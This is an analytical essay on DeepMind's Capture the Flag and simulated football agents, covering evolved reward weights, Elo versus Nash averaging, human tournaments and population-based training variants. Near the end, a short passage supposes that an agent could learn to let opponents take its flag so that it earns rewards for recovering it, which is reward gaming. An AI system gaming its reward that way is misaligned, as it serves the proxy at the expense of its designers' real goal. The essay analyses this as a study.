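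Rewarding more events may also have helped agents in two ways apart from incentives. First, the policy network received its last reward as an input, so an agent with evolved rewards got a signal when, for example, the opponents picked up its team's flag. An agent on default points got a zero and had to get this information from the flag status on its screen. Second, the network was trained on a side task of predicting rewards from three successive images, and half of the examples came from moments with a non-zero reward. With thirteen rewarded events instead of six, those examples covered more of what happens in a match, so the network could have learned to recognise more of those events.

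The scale of the rewards is a less likely explanation. In both populations, PBT tuned the weights of the side tasks and the bonus for varied actions, so it could compensate for default points that were too large or too small overall.

Jaderberg and colleagues called the default points "hand tuned reward shaping", but Quake's designers chose them to score human players in 1999. The name makes the comparison look more demanding than it was, since no one had adjusted the points to train agents. Three further versions would separate the explanations:

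| Version | Events rewarded | Weights | What it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 13 | +1 or −1, fixed | Whether rewarding more events is enough |
| Hand-tuned weights | 13 | Best that researchers find by trial, fixed | Whether evolution finds better weights than people |
| Frozen evolved weights | 13 | Final evolved weights, fixed from the start | Whether the weights need to change during training |

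If equal reward weights produced 23 flags, the gain would come from rewarding more events, and evolution would have added little. If frozen evolved weights did much worse than weights that kept evolving, then changing the weights during training would matter, as changing the settings did in the 2017 PBT experiments. The frozen weights are likely to do worse, since weights from late in training may not suit an agent that has just started.

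Even if hand-tuned reward weights matched the evolved ones, evolution might still be the better method, because it spares researchers a separate training run for each set of weights they try. Researchers would still need to compare the two to tell whether evolved rewards made the agents stronger or only saved work.

### Rating soccer teams that beat each other in a circle

The soccer researchers had no scripted bots or human players to measure their agents against. Liu and colleagues therefore chose opponents from ten teams they had already trained by various methods, each for 25 billion frames. They played a million matches among these teams and found that three of them formed a circle:

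- Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against team B.
- Team B won or drew 71.1% of its matches against team C.
- Team C won or drew 65.3% of its matches against team A.

Elo ratings can't represent a cycle of teams that each beat the next, because if A is rated above B and B above C, A must also be rated above C. B had the highest Elo rating of the ten teams, 1084, followed by C at 1069, and A was fifth at 1016. Liu and colleagues calculated from these ratings that B should win 62% of its matches against A, though the usual formula gives about 60%. B won only 40.3% of them.

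*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), a DeepMind overview, contrasts bobsleigh, where teams hardly affect one another and finishing times are enough to rank them, with football, where a team's result depends on its opponent. The flag-fetching test is like bobsleigh in this respect, while matches between agents are like football.

In the extreme case of rock-paper-scissors with one player for each move, Elo gives all three players the same rating and predicts an even chance in every match, although each result is certain. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) concludes that Elo has no predictive power in such games. Ratings also depend on who takes part. If a second scissors player joins, rock gets the highest rating without changing how it plays, because it now wins two of its three matches. Paper wins one, and each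 scissors player wins one, loses one and draws one.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging to solve this problem. It treats the table of results as a game in which two people each choose a team, or a random mixture of teams, and are scored on how their choices do against each other. The method finds a mixture that no other choice can beat on average, known as a Nash equilibrium, and takes the most evenly spread one if there are several. A team's rating is its average result against that mixture. With one rock player, one paper player and two scissors players, the mixture is one third rock, one third paper and one sixth each scissors player. All four score zero against it, so adding the second scissors player doesn't change the ratings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) lists this resistance to copies among the method's advantages.

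For three teams in a circle, we can calculate the mixture directly. Let a be A's margin over B (wins minus losses, as a share of matches), b be B's margin over C, and c be C's margin over A. If the mixture contains the teams in proportions x, y and z, then A's average margin against it is ay − cz, and B's is bz − ax. Both must be zero, which gives

x : y : z = b : c : a

Each team's weight is therefore proportional to the margin between the other two. If we ignore draws, the soccer results give margins of 0.194 between A and B, 0.422 between B and C, and 0.306 between A and C. The weights are then about 46% for A, 33% for B and 21% for C. Counting draws would change these numbers, but they show how A can have the largest weight despite ranking fifth by Elo. A matters because it stops B from being the best choice against everyone.

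Nash averaging gave positive weights to teams A, B and C and zero to the other seven. Liu and colleagues used those three as fixed opponents for later agents, weighting each result by the opponent's weight.

Researchers disagree about how much circles matter in general. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that they have been observed in StarCraft II and Dota 2, but its subtitle describes real-world games as "Transitive, not Additive". In such games, players can be ranked, but the gap between two players' Elo ratings doesn't reliably predict how often each will win. If this holds for Capture the Flag, Elo could rank the agents correctly while giving inaccurate win probabilities.

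### What each soccer component added

Liu and colleagues measured performance by expected goal difference against the three chosen teams. Because a match ends at the first goal, this is the share of matches won minus the share lost. An agent with a difference of 0.2 might win 50% of its matches, lose 30% and draw 20%.

They began with agents that had no memory and learned only from scoring and conceding, then added components one by one.

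Performance across the population rose quickly once copying began at 2 billion steps. Part of this gain was automatic, because replacing weak agents with copies of strong ones raises the average even if the best agent doesn't improve.

Agents given the two speed signals as shaping rewards started winning early against an opponent that acted at random, while agents without them took longer. Liu and colleagues argued that evolving the signals' weights made the signals less likely to cause poor play later.

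Giving agents memory, through an LSTM in both the policy and the critic, helped them reach an even goal difference sooner. Liu and colleagues reported "22B vs 35B steps" without saying clearly which agent took which time, but the agent with memory almost certainly took 22 billion, since they also reported that it reached a goal difference of 0.2 at 35 billion. They credited the critic's memory for the improvement. When the critic had memory, a policy with memory seemed to do worse against the three teams than a policy without it, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to its own population.

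Giving each reward signal its own value estimate and discount factor cut the number of steps needed to reach a goal difference of 0.2 from 35 billion to 15 billion. In the long run, however, the agent with separate discounts did worse against the three teams than the same agent without them.

None of these steps isolates the effect of evolved reward weights. Every version with the speed signals also evolved their weights, so the two benefits can't be separated. The step that added evolution also changed more than the reward weights, because evolution tuned learning rates and the discount factor too. A version with the speed signals but no evolution would have shown whether fixed weights lead to the poor play that Liu and colleagues expected. The falling weight on running at the ball is consistent with their argument, but it doesn't show how well the agents would have played if the weight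 had stayed the same.

### The 50,000-match tournament

Liu and colleagues also ran a tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five populations, each trained for 50 billion frames. All five had evolution. From the lowest Elo rating to the highest, they were:

1. no memory, no speed signals
2. no memory, with speed signals
3. speed signals and a critic with memory
4. speed signals, a critic with memory and separate discounts
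5. speed signals, separate discounts, and memory in both critic and policy

Each addition improved a team's rating, though memory in the policy helped only marginally. Against the three chosen teams, but not in these ratings, memory had seemed to be a disadvantage.

The rank of the agent with separate discounts also depends on the measure. The table compares this agent with the version that had the same memory and speed signals but a single discount factor.

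| Measure | Result for the agent with separate discounts |
|---|---|
| Steps to reach a goal difference of 0.2 against the three chosen teams | Better: 15 billion against 35 billion |
| Goal difference against those teams late in training | Worse |
| Elo in the 50,000-match tournament | Highest of the five teams, but its single-discount rival is not on the list |

The first two measures, learning speed and final strength, use the same opponents. Learning speed matters more when computing is limited, but a researcher who can train for longer would choose the agent that finishes stronger. The tournament uses different opponents. Liu and colleagues took the disagreement between the measures as a sign that their training populations were less varied than the chosen teams, so an agent could become very good against familiar kinds of players but less good against others.

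The Elo result is weaker still because the ranking omits the version that, on the Nash measure, had beaten the agent with separate discounts. Liu and colleagues described the tournament as one between all their trained agents, and adding that version might have changed who came first. A direct match between the two would not settle which is better overall, since agent A usually avoided defeat by agent B and B usually avoided defeat by agent C, yet A did worse against C.

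## Why did the Capture the Flag agents beat human players?

The Capture the Flag agents usually beat people, partly because they tagged faster and more accurately. That was probably not the only reason, because agents trained with a delay close to human reaction time still won most of their matches. Those agents made about as many tags as people did, but did more with the flags. Two professional games testers found a way to beat the original agents by spending hours on a single map.

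### A tournament with 40 people

Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of first-person video games and ran five tournaments of eight people each. Each person read the rules, played two matches against Quake's scripted bots, and then played seven matches in teams of two. The organisers drew the teams at random from people, full FTW agents and FTW agents without the two-speed memory network. Neither the people nor the agents had seen the maps before. The players did not know which of the others were agents, and they could not communicate.

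On average, two FTW agents captured 16 more flags per match than two people. The agents must therefore have averaged at least one capture every 19 seconds of a five-minute match. No team of two people beat two agents, and teams of one person and one agent had a 5% chance of beating them.

Ignoring draws, replacing one of two equal agents with a person cut the team's chance of winning from 50% to 5%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 510 points under the Elo formula for teams. Two people would then be about 1,020 points behind two agents and would win about one match in 360. The 40 people played seven matches each, so at most 140 matches included a team of two people. Even if all of those had been against two FTW agents, the most likely number of human wins would have been zero.

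The researchers had too few matches to rate each person reliably, so they pooled the best eight as "strong" players and the other 32 as "average" players. In a chart in Jaderberg and colleagues' 2019 public account, the agents passed the average players after about 100,000 training matches and the strong players after about 180,000. Training ended at 450,000.

These matches can't show how much the evolved rewards helped against people, because both kinds of agent in the tournament had them. Agents that learned from Quake's default points never played the 40 participants, so only their Elo ratings allow a comparison.

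The agents also had far more practice. Each person played for 45 minutes, in nine five-minute matches, and had to learn a new maze in almost every one. Each agent had played more than four years of game time on maps from the same generator. The participants' experience of other games would have helped with aiming and moving, but less with finding a flag quickly in this kind of maze.

In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than human players. If participants still did not know which players were agents, bias for or against machines can't explain the result. But they may have given better ratings to teammates who helped them win. The public account does not include the questions or the scores, so it is hard to tell whether the survey measured cooperation or skill.

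### Faster and more accurate tagging

Jaderberg and colleagues compared how agents and people tagged opponents:

| Measure | FTW agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tags that hit | 80% | 48% |
| Average time from first seeing an opponent to attempting a tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time from first seeing an opponent to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Share of tags made from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

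The researchers measured reaction times in matches against level 3 bots, counting only opponents within 1.5 map units. The clock started when an opponent entered the player's 90-degree field of view. The player could attempt a tag once the opponent was within a 10-degree cone at the centre. For both agents and people, the opponent reached this cone in less than 200 ms on average, so most of the human delay came afterwards.

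Human players had some advantages over the agents. They saw a sharper picture that updated 60 times a second, and they could aim more finely because an agent could turn at only two speeds and tilt its view at only one speed. This may be why agents almost never tagged opponents from a distance.

A simplified duel shows how much speed and accuracy could matter at close range. Two players take turns firing until one hits the other, with no movement, cover or shields. The table gives the agent's chance of winning against a person who hits 48% of the time.

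| Agent's accuracy | Who fires first | Agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | Random | 50% |
| 48% | Always the agent | 66% |
| 80% | Random | 68% |
| 80% | Always the agent | 89% |

In this example, the two advantages contribute about equally, and together they let the agent win nearly nine in ten duels. Winning duels matters a lot because a tagged carrier drops the flag.

Reaction time did not explain why strong human players won more than average ones, though, because the two groups' response times did not differ significantly.

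### Making the agents worse at tagging

To find out how much tagging accuracy mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues cancelled a random share of the agents' tags without retraining the agents. Cutting accuracy from 80% to 40% reduced the agents' chance of winning from 100% to 90%. At human accuracy, the agents still won more often than people did. The researchers concluded that accuracy was only one factor in the agents' success.

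The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the opponents were level 3 bots. The agents were so far ahead of these bots that they could lose a lot of skill before their win rate fell much. Against people, the same drop in accuracy might have made them lose many more matches. At human accuracy, the agents' average lead in flags was also about the same as the human players' lead. The human group could have the same average lead but a lower win rate because it mixed strong players, who probably won by a lot, with weak players, who probably lost by a lot. However, the agents had no chance to adapt to missing more often, and retraining might have recovered some of the loss.

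The researchers slowed the agents' tagging in the same way, by cancelling some of their tags. The agents won as often as before when their average time to a successful tag rose to 375 ms, but at 448 ms their win rate fell to 85%. Cancelling even more tags did not slow them further, so the test never reached the human average of 627 ms. The test also imitated slow reactions poorly, because the agents still saw opponents at once and could keep aiming at them while their tags failed.

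### Agents that trained with a delay

To test reaction time more directly, Jaderberg and colleagues later trained agents that received each observation 267 ms late, a delay of four steps at the agents' rate of 15 steps per second. If this delay simply added to the original agents' 258 ms, the new agents would take about 525 ms to attempt a tag, close to the human 559 ms. This is only a rough estimate, since an agent trained with a delay can learn to anticipate where an opponent will be.

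Strong human players won 21% of their matches against the delayed agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The public account does not include the makeup of the human players' teams, but its chart has event counts for delayed agents both as teammates and as opponents, so at least some matches probably paired a person with an agent. Ignoring draws, a 21% win rate puts each strong player about 115 points behind the delayed agents if both members of the team were people, or about 230 points behind if one was a delayed agent. Both gaps are smaller than the roughly 300 points between strong players and the original agents, which suggests that the delay weakened the agents but did not eliminate their lead.

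Delayed agents made about as many tags as people did, but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. This is the best evidence that the agents had an advantage beyond reflexes. However, the similar totals don't prove that agents and people were equally good at tagging. The delay didn't directly limit the agents' accuracy, so they may have needed fewer attempts. They could also have gained more from the same number of tags by choosing opponents who were carrying the flag. Neither the preprint nor the public account includes a test of agents limited to both human reaction time and human accuracy.

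The flag-fetching test involved no tagging, so comparing people and agents on it would separate navigation and teamwork from reflexes. However, the published results cover only agents and scripted bots.

### Two professional testers

In a separate study, Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to find weaknesses in the agents. The testers played as a team against two FTW agents and, unlike the tournament players, could talk to each other. They began with a single complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours of practice, they won consistently by mapping the agents' preferred routes and coordinating their captures to avoid them.

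The researchers then generated a new map for every match, as in training. The testers could not find a reliable strategy, winning 25% of matches and drawing 6.3%. These percentages fit 4 wins, 1 draw and 11 losses in 16 matches, or the same proportions in a larger number of matches. If there were only 16 matches, the testers' true win rate could plausibly have been between about 7% and 52%.

The preprint gives two practice times for the human players, which apply to different maps. Six hours, the figure in the supplement, was enough for them to win consistently on the fixed map. Twelve hours, the figure in the main text, is how long they had practiced when they won 25% of games on changing maps. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind gets software agents to work together* (2019) matches the times to the maps in the same way, but it gives twelve hours as a total, which may include the six on the fixed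 map.

The *Science* version by Jaderberg and colleagues kept the result that two professionals usually lost to the agents after twelve hours, which Dawn's *Rise of the machines* quotes. According to IEEE Spectrum, only a supplementary document reported that the professionals had learned to win consistently on one fixed map after six hours. The preprint's main text also leaves this out.

The fixed map helped the testers because they could learn from one match to the next, while the agents' networks stayed the same. During training, the agents usually played on a map that their opponents did not know in advance, so predictable routes did them little harm, and selection based on match results would have done little to favour agents that varied their routes.

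According to the public account, "exploitability testers", presumably the same two people, also won 30% of matches against the delayed agents, compared with 25% against the original agents. If the agents had won mainly because of their reflexes, a delay of a quarter of a second should have helped the testers more. But the difference is too small to interpret if there were only a few dozen matches, and the testers may also have had more practice by then.

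### What "human-level" covered

Both the preprint and the *Science* version have "human-level performance" in their titles, but the matches that support this claim used a simplified Quake. Every player carried the same tagging gadget, and the full game's other gadgets and pickups were removed. The tournament with 40 people used indoor maps of 17 by 17 cells and teams of two. The agents also trained on hilly outdoor maps and played in teams of one to four, but the tournament did not test them outdoors or in other team sizes.

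The level of the human players also limits the claim. All 40 had played first-person games, but "strong" meant only that a player was among the best eight of this group. The researchers reported no matches against Quake III professionals, although the game had a professional scene. The two testers were professionals at testing games, which takes different skills from winning Quake tournaments. The ban on communication also removed one way teammates normally coordinate, although the testers, who could talk, still lost most of their matches on changing maps.

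In 2019 Jaderberg and colleagues reported first results from the full game, which included gadgets, pickups, several game modes and maps that professionals played on. The agents were only "starting to challenge" the researchers in test matches of this version.

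## When does selection by match results set rewards badly?

Selection by match results can favour a good reward weight only if the benefit shows up before the program next compares the agents, the agents differ from one another, and results depend more on skill than on luck. In their 2018 preprint, Jaderberg and colleagues named three related limits of their method: the difficulty of keeping a population diverse, the greediness of population-based training, and the noise that credit assignment adds to reinforcement learning. They did not measure how much any of these reduced their agents' performance. Later researchers measured greediness and loss of diversity, but for learning rates and similar settings, not reward weights.

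### A benefit that comes too late

Suppose a mutation gives a Capture the Flag agent a larger penalty when the other team captures a flag. The agent starts staying near its base before it has learned to defend well, so at first it wins less often than an otherwise identical agent with the old penalty. In this invented example, it is 95 rating points behind after 1,000 matches and then closes the gap by 5 points every 1,000 matches.

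| Matches since the mutation | Rating gap | Chance that two new agents beat two old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −95 | 25% |
| 5,000 | −75 | 30% |
| 10,000 | −50 | 36% |
| 20,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 40,000 | +100 | 76% |

Over a run of 450,000 matches the larger penalty is clearly better, but selection would probably remove it. Suppose the program compares agents every 1,000 matches, and an agent copies any rival with at least a 70% chance of beating it. The new agent could then lose its penalty at any of the first five comparisons. If the weaker agent always copies, it could lose the penalty at any comparison in the first 20,000 matches. A single 20% change to one weight would rarely set an agent back by as much as 95 points, so the 70% threshold would keep many smaller changes from being copied over.

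Waiting longer between comparisons creates a different problem, because the weights get fewer chances to change. With a wait of 20,000 matches, the run allows only about 22 rounds of evolution. At a 5% chance of mutation per copy, each weight would change about once along a line of descent, but doubling a weight takes four increases.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, measured greediness by comparing PBT with random search, which involves no copying. They used five tasks from Brax, a physics simulator, in which simulated bodies learn to move. Each method used 32 agents and searched over the learning rate and the entropy cost. PBT compared the agents every million steps. The table gives average scores over seven runs, leaving out the highest and lowest.

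| Task | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 1 billion steps | Random search, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,348 | 9,021 | 16,171 | 17,713 |
| Hopper | 2,542 | 2,437 | 2,519 | 2,498 |
| Ant | 6,820 | 6,858 | 7,900 | 9,050 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,914 | 4,906 | 5,143 | 5,503 |
| Walker2D | 3,822 | 3,309 | 3,870 | 7,005 |

On Walker2D, PBT led at 50 million steps but gained almost nothing over the next 950 million. Doulazmi and colleagues attributed such results to repeated cuts in the learning rate. A lower rate often brings a quick gain, because the agent refines what it already does. Agents with higher rates then lose the comparison and copy the lower rate, until no agent learns fast enough to find anything better. In one Humanoid run, the score stopped improving after 340 million steps. Humanoid has narrow optima, such as running on one leg,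 and an agent that moves away from such an optimum loses a lot of reward at first.

It is less clear whether reward weights get stuck in the same way. In soccer, a greedy search would be expected to favour a bonus for running at the ball, because it helps beginners quickly, yet the bonus's weight fell early in training. But the soccer agents with separate discount factors learned faster than their rivals and finished weaker against the three test teams, as we would expect from greedy tuning. Liu and colleagues blamed a lack of variety among the training opponents, and their published results don't separate the two explanations.

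### Ratings that depend on the current population

Elo predicts match results from the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every agent's rating changes no prediction. In soccer, each match added as many points to the winners as it took from the losers. If an agent kept its rating when it copied another, as the written procedure implies, the average rating of the 32 agents stayed at its starting value however much they improved.

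The published Capture the Flag curves avoid this problem because Jaderberg and colleagues included Quake's scripted bots in the evaluation matches and typically fixed the level 4 bot's rating at 1000 points. The evolutionary step used ratings from training matches, in which the agents played only one another, so it had no such reference.

A reward table can spread because it suits the current opponents. In an invented example, agent X has a large reward for tagging and wins 60% of its matches against the population, but only 35% against careful players from outside it. Agent Y wins 45% against the population and 65% against the careful players. Selection favours X, and as its table spreads, more training matches become contests in aggressive tagging. Y's table may disappear before the population contains the careful players it does well against. Circular results like those in soccer make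 this worse, because the best table then depends on which teams are common.

Fixed opponents would give a steadier measure, but they have to be about as good as the agents. The trained Capture the Flag agents beat level 3 bots almost every time, so results against those bots could hardly show whether one good reward table was slightly better than another.

### Related agents and lucky agents

In both games, the teammates, opponents and reward tables all came from the population, so copying made all three less varied. This matters because Jaderberg and colleagues used a population partly to stabilise training with varied players.

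If half of the 30 agents copied another at random in each round, only one starting table of reward weights would be left after about an eighth of the run, on average. From then on, all the variety would come from mutation. Any two agents would share an ancestor from about 29 rounds earlier, and their two lines of descent would include about 29 copies in total since then, so a given weight would have mutated only once or twice. The population would be searching close to a single table and could reach a very different one only through many small steps.

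Doulazmi and colleagues tested the effect of copying alone by giving all 32 agents the same fixed settings and letting PBT copy only the networks. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, this did better than 32 independent agents, because copying spread the networks that had happened to explore well. But copying could also make the population do worse than the independent agents, which the researchers attributed to lost diversity. They concluded that a sizeable share of PBT's gains comes from copying lucky networks rather than from finding better settings.

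In the Capture the Flag ablations, fetched flags rose from 9 to 14 when a population replaced self-play, and part of that gain may have come from copying lucky networks. Such copying is less likely to explain the rise from 14 to 23 with evolved rewards, because both of those populations copied networks.

Luck in matches also affects ratings. As a rough calculation, ignoring draws, a Capture the Flag rating based on 1,000 even matches has a standard error of about 11 points if the other players' ratings are known exactly. Luck would therefore rarely produce the 74-point gap that a 70% threshold requires. In soccer, a settled rating fluctuates by about 4 points with the update factor of 0.1, and would fluctuate by about 13 with a factor of 1. But the smaller factor also makes ratings lag behind changes in skill, so selection could keep or replace a soccer agent's reward weights based on how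 the agent used to play.

Credit assignment adds luck to training, and more accurate ratings can't remove it. Each network update relies on a noisy estimate of which actions mattered, so two agents with the same reward table can end up with different skills. If this spread their ratings with a standard deviation of 40 points, and a better table were worth 10 points, the agent with the better table would be ahead in only about 57% of comparisons. In the other 43%, the leading agent would play better because of luck in training, but selection would still favor its worse reward table.

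### What the improved methods change

Dalibard and Jaderberg tried to correct PBT's greediness in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (FIRE PBT) by dividing the population into a chain of groups. The last group selects for current performance, as ordinary PBT does. Each earlier group selects for networks that will improve quickly once they train with the next group's settings.

Separate training processes called evaluators measure how fast networks improve. An evaluator copies a network from one group and the settings of the best agent in the next group, then trains the network with those settings and records its learning curve. To compare two curves, the program finds the stretch where both networks performed about equally well and checks which one reached a higher score from there. This relies on the assumption that, of two networks with similar performance and settings,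 the one improving faster will end up better.

On the image-recognition task, ordinary PBT's learning-rate schedules had fallen about 5 percentage points short of a hand-tuned one. FIRE PBT's schedules matched the hand-tuned schedule when rerun, reaching 76.5% accuracy. On two simulated movement tasks, with three runs per method, FIRE PBT learned faster and finished with better performance than PBT and random search.

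The idea could suit reward weights. A set of weights that strongly rewards flag pickups would get credit if its agents then improved quickly under weights tied more closely to winning. But the evaluators need a score that is comparable throughout training, and a win rate changes meaning as the opponents improve.

Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, kept the copying but replaced random mutation. Their method, PB2, records how much each agent improved over each interval and with which settings. It fits a Gaussian process to these records, a statistical model that predicts the gain for any settings and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The program then picks the settings x with the highest value of

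μ(x) + √β × σ(x)

Here μ(x) is the predicted gain, σ(x) is the uncertainty, and β controls how strongly the program favours settings with high uncertainty. Older records count for less because the best settings change during training.

With only four agents, PB2 scored 24% to 57% higher than PBT on three of four control tasks and 8% lower on the fourth. PBT did worse than random search on three of the four. With eight agents, PB2 scored 5% and 11% higher than PBT on the two tasks tested.

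PB2 would help a search over reward weights cross a wide range without many 20% steps, but it is still greedy. Its guarantee compares each choice with the best choice for that interval, and assumes the gain depends only on the time and the current settings. A weight that leads to more losses now but more wins later therefore counts as a bad choice. Doulazmi and colleagues found that PB2 also fell behind random search in long runs, although they used 32 agents and PB2 was meant for smaller populations.

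Their own method splits the 32 agents into four groups of eight, which compare their members every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. When an agent from a slower group outperforms one in a faster group, the faster group can copy its network and settings. A slower group copies only the network from a faster one and trains it with the settings of its own best agent, which stops short-sighted settings from spreading. After a billion steps, this method beat PBT and random search on all five tasks, scoring 9,545 on Walker2D and 23,793 on Humanoid. For reward weights, however, the rule for slower groups would make a network trained with one set of weights continue training with another.

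Noise was a main concern for Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight copies of a language model and compared them on small validation sets, in one case 229 puzzles. At an accuracy near 50%, a score on that set has a standard error of up to 3.3 percentage points, so the best of eight equally good models could easily score almost 5 points above average by chance. Xu and colleagues therefore let only the weakest quarter change, and set two margins. A model in that quarter copies a stronger model if it trails the best one by more than the larger margin. If it trails by an amount between the two margins, it keeps its network and mutates only its settings. With the same total computation, this population did better than eight independent runs on all four sets of tasks.

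| Method | Main problem addressed | Settings tuned in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* | Greediness | Learning rate, and a limit on policy changes |
| PB2, Parker-Holder and colleagues | Inefficient random mutation | Learning rate, batch size and other algorithm settings |
| Several waiting times, Doulazmi and colleagues | Greediness and lost diversity | Learning rate and entropy cost |
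| Population-based post-training, Xu and colleagues | Noisy scores, among others | Learning rate, training objective, choice of tasks and others |

None of the settings listed here is a reward weight, so any benefit for evolved rewards has to be inferred. That inference is uncertain because a learning rate affects how fast an agent learns, while a reward weight affects what it learns to do.

### Learning the weights by gradient

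A program can calculate which way each weight should move instead of trying out altered weights. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) did this in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. Their agent learns from the task's own reward plus a learned internal reward, and the program adjusts the internal reward to increase only the task's reward.

Applied to winning matches, the method has two steps. Let θ be the numbers that define the policy network, w the reward weights, J_in the internal return and J_win the chance of winning. Then

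θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_in(θ, w)

w′ = w + β ∇_w J_win(θ′)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase, and α and β set the step sizes. The first line is an ordinary learning step. The second changes the weights in the direction that would have made the updated policy win more. The weights affect winning only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

∇_w J_win(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J_win(θ′) × ∂θ′/∂w

For a table like the one in Capture the Flag, this becomes quite simple. The internal return is the sum of each weight w_i times J_i, the discounted number of times event i happens. Leaving out the side tasks, the derivative for one weight is

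∂J_win/∂w_i = α × (∇J_win · ∇J_i)

The dot product is positive when the two directions broadly agree. A weight therefore rises if learning to cause the event also makes the policy better at winning, and falls if it makes the policy worse. It can also change sign, which was not possible with mutation in Capture the Flag.

In the toy problem from the 2017 PBT work, one learner had a weight of 0 on its second number and so never improved it. With α = 0.1, the formula gives an initial derivative of about 0.26 for the first weight and 0.32 for the second. A single learner would therefore start rewarding the number it had ignored, without a second learner to copy.

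The formula's main drawback is that it requires ∇J_win, the direction in which to change the policy so that it wins more. This is easy to calculate in the toy problem, but in Capture the Flag it would have to come from match results, the same sparse signal from which an agent without other rewards had learned nothing. PBT requires only a comparison of how often two agents win.

The method also evaluates the weights after only one network update, while Capture the Flag agents went through about 1,400 updates in each burn-in period. Evaluating the weights after more updates requires differentiating through the whole chain, which takes more memory and computation for each update added. If a neural network computes the reward, the program also has to calculate how the policy's gradient changes with that network's parameters.

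Zheng, Oh and Singh found that agents with the learned reward did better on most of their Atari games and simulated movement tasks. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) later addressed the short-sightedness in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* by training the reward to increase an agent's return over a lifetime of many episodes. In small test environments, the learned rewards encouraged useful exploration and also worked for agents with other learning algorithms. Neither project involved teams that learn from wins and losses.

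### Was the policy trained to win or to earn its internal reward?

Reinforcement learning trained each policy only to earn its internal reward, while match results decided which agents the program copied. Jaderberg and colleagues called the internal reward a "proxy for winning" and intended its weights to adapt until maximising the reward also maximised the chance of winning.

A table of thirteen weights can't correspond exactly to winning, because the weights don't depend on the score. A capture earns the same reward at 5–5 as at 9–0, although it matters far more to the result at 5–5. With half a minute left, a player trying to win would protect a one-flag lead but take risks when one flag behind. The internal reward gives an agent no reason to play these two situations differently.

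Selection could still have produced some play that the internal reward does not explain. The program copied whole networks, so a habit that won matches could spread even if it earned no internal reward. But reinforcement learning then continued for at least another 1,000 matches, and would tend to remove the habit if it reduced the agent's reward.

A direct test would start matches 30 seconds from the end, with the agents either one flag ahead or one behind, and compare how often they defend in each case. The agents would need to know the score, which Jaderberg and colleagues did not list among the on-screen information. Their preprint describes no such test.

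In soccer, the score can't cause this problem because the first goal ends the match. With equal weights on scoring and conceding, no speed signals and no discounting, the internal return would equal the match result. The evolved settings moved towards this as the weight on running at the ball shrank, the discount factors for goals rose and the penalty for conceding recovered late in training. This fits the claim by Liu and colleagues that the agents' rewards became more aligned with the team's objective. The alignment was still incomplete, because a 20% mutation can shrink a speed bonus but never remove it.

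The gap is not necessarily a fault, because Singh and colleagues showed that an agent with a limited view or memory can do better with a reward that differs from its designer's goal. The risk would be greater if the agents kept learning after selection stopped. A Capture the Flag agent could then learn to let opponents take its flag so it could earn rewards for winning it back, and the program would not replace it even if it lost matches as a result.

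## Did later agents keep evolving their rewards?

DeepMind kept evolving reward weights in its next football project, and evolution tuned more of the training than before. Most other projects handled rare rewards differently. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, learned from human games first. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, used a reward table that its designers wrote by hand.

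### Three stages of humanoid training

In the 2021 project, published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, Liu and colleagues replaced the simple bodies of 2019 with humanoids. A humanoid that moves at random falls over and almost never scores, so they trained the players in three stages.

In the first stage, the players learned to move like people. The researchers cut about 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion capture from acted football scenes into 1,245 snippets of 4 to 8 seconds. They trained a separate policy to imitate each snippet, then trained a single network to reproduce them all. This network, the motor module, turns 60 numbers and the body's current pose into joint movements. It stayed fixed for the rest of the project. Players then learned to choose the 60 numbers instead of controlling each joint, so even random choices tended to produce coordinated movement.

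In the second stage, players practised four drills alone: following a moving target, dribbling after one, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant spot. Each drill had its own population, and PBT tuned the weights of the shaping rewards. PBT compared players by their drill scores, since they played no matches. For each drill, the researchers then trained another network, called a drill prior, to copy the best player's movements without seeing the target. The dribbling prior, for example, dribbles but has no particular destination.

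In the third stage, a population of 16 agents learned two-against-two football for 80 billion steps, which took about six weeks. Matches lasted 45 seconds and continued after a goal, so the explicit penalty for conceding mattered more than it had in 2019.

### What evolution tuned

The players learned from four signals:

| Signal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Scoring | +1 when the player's team scores |
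| Conceding | −1 when the other team scores |
| Speed to ball | The player's speed towards the ball, if no teammate is closer to it |
| Ball speed to goal | The ball's speed towards the opponents' goal |

As in the 2019 system, each signal had its own evolved weight and discount factor. The condition on speed to the ball was new. Previously both teammates gained by running at the ball, but now the one farther away gained nothing unless it overtook the other. In 2019 evolution had to shrink the incentive to chase the ball, and now the researchers had removed part of it by hand. Teammates still crowded the ball during the first day of training, so the condition was not enough to produce teamwork.

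Evolution also tuned a penalty for moving unlike the drill priors:

penalty = λ × KL(policy ‖ β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄)

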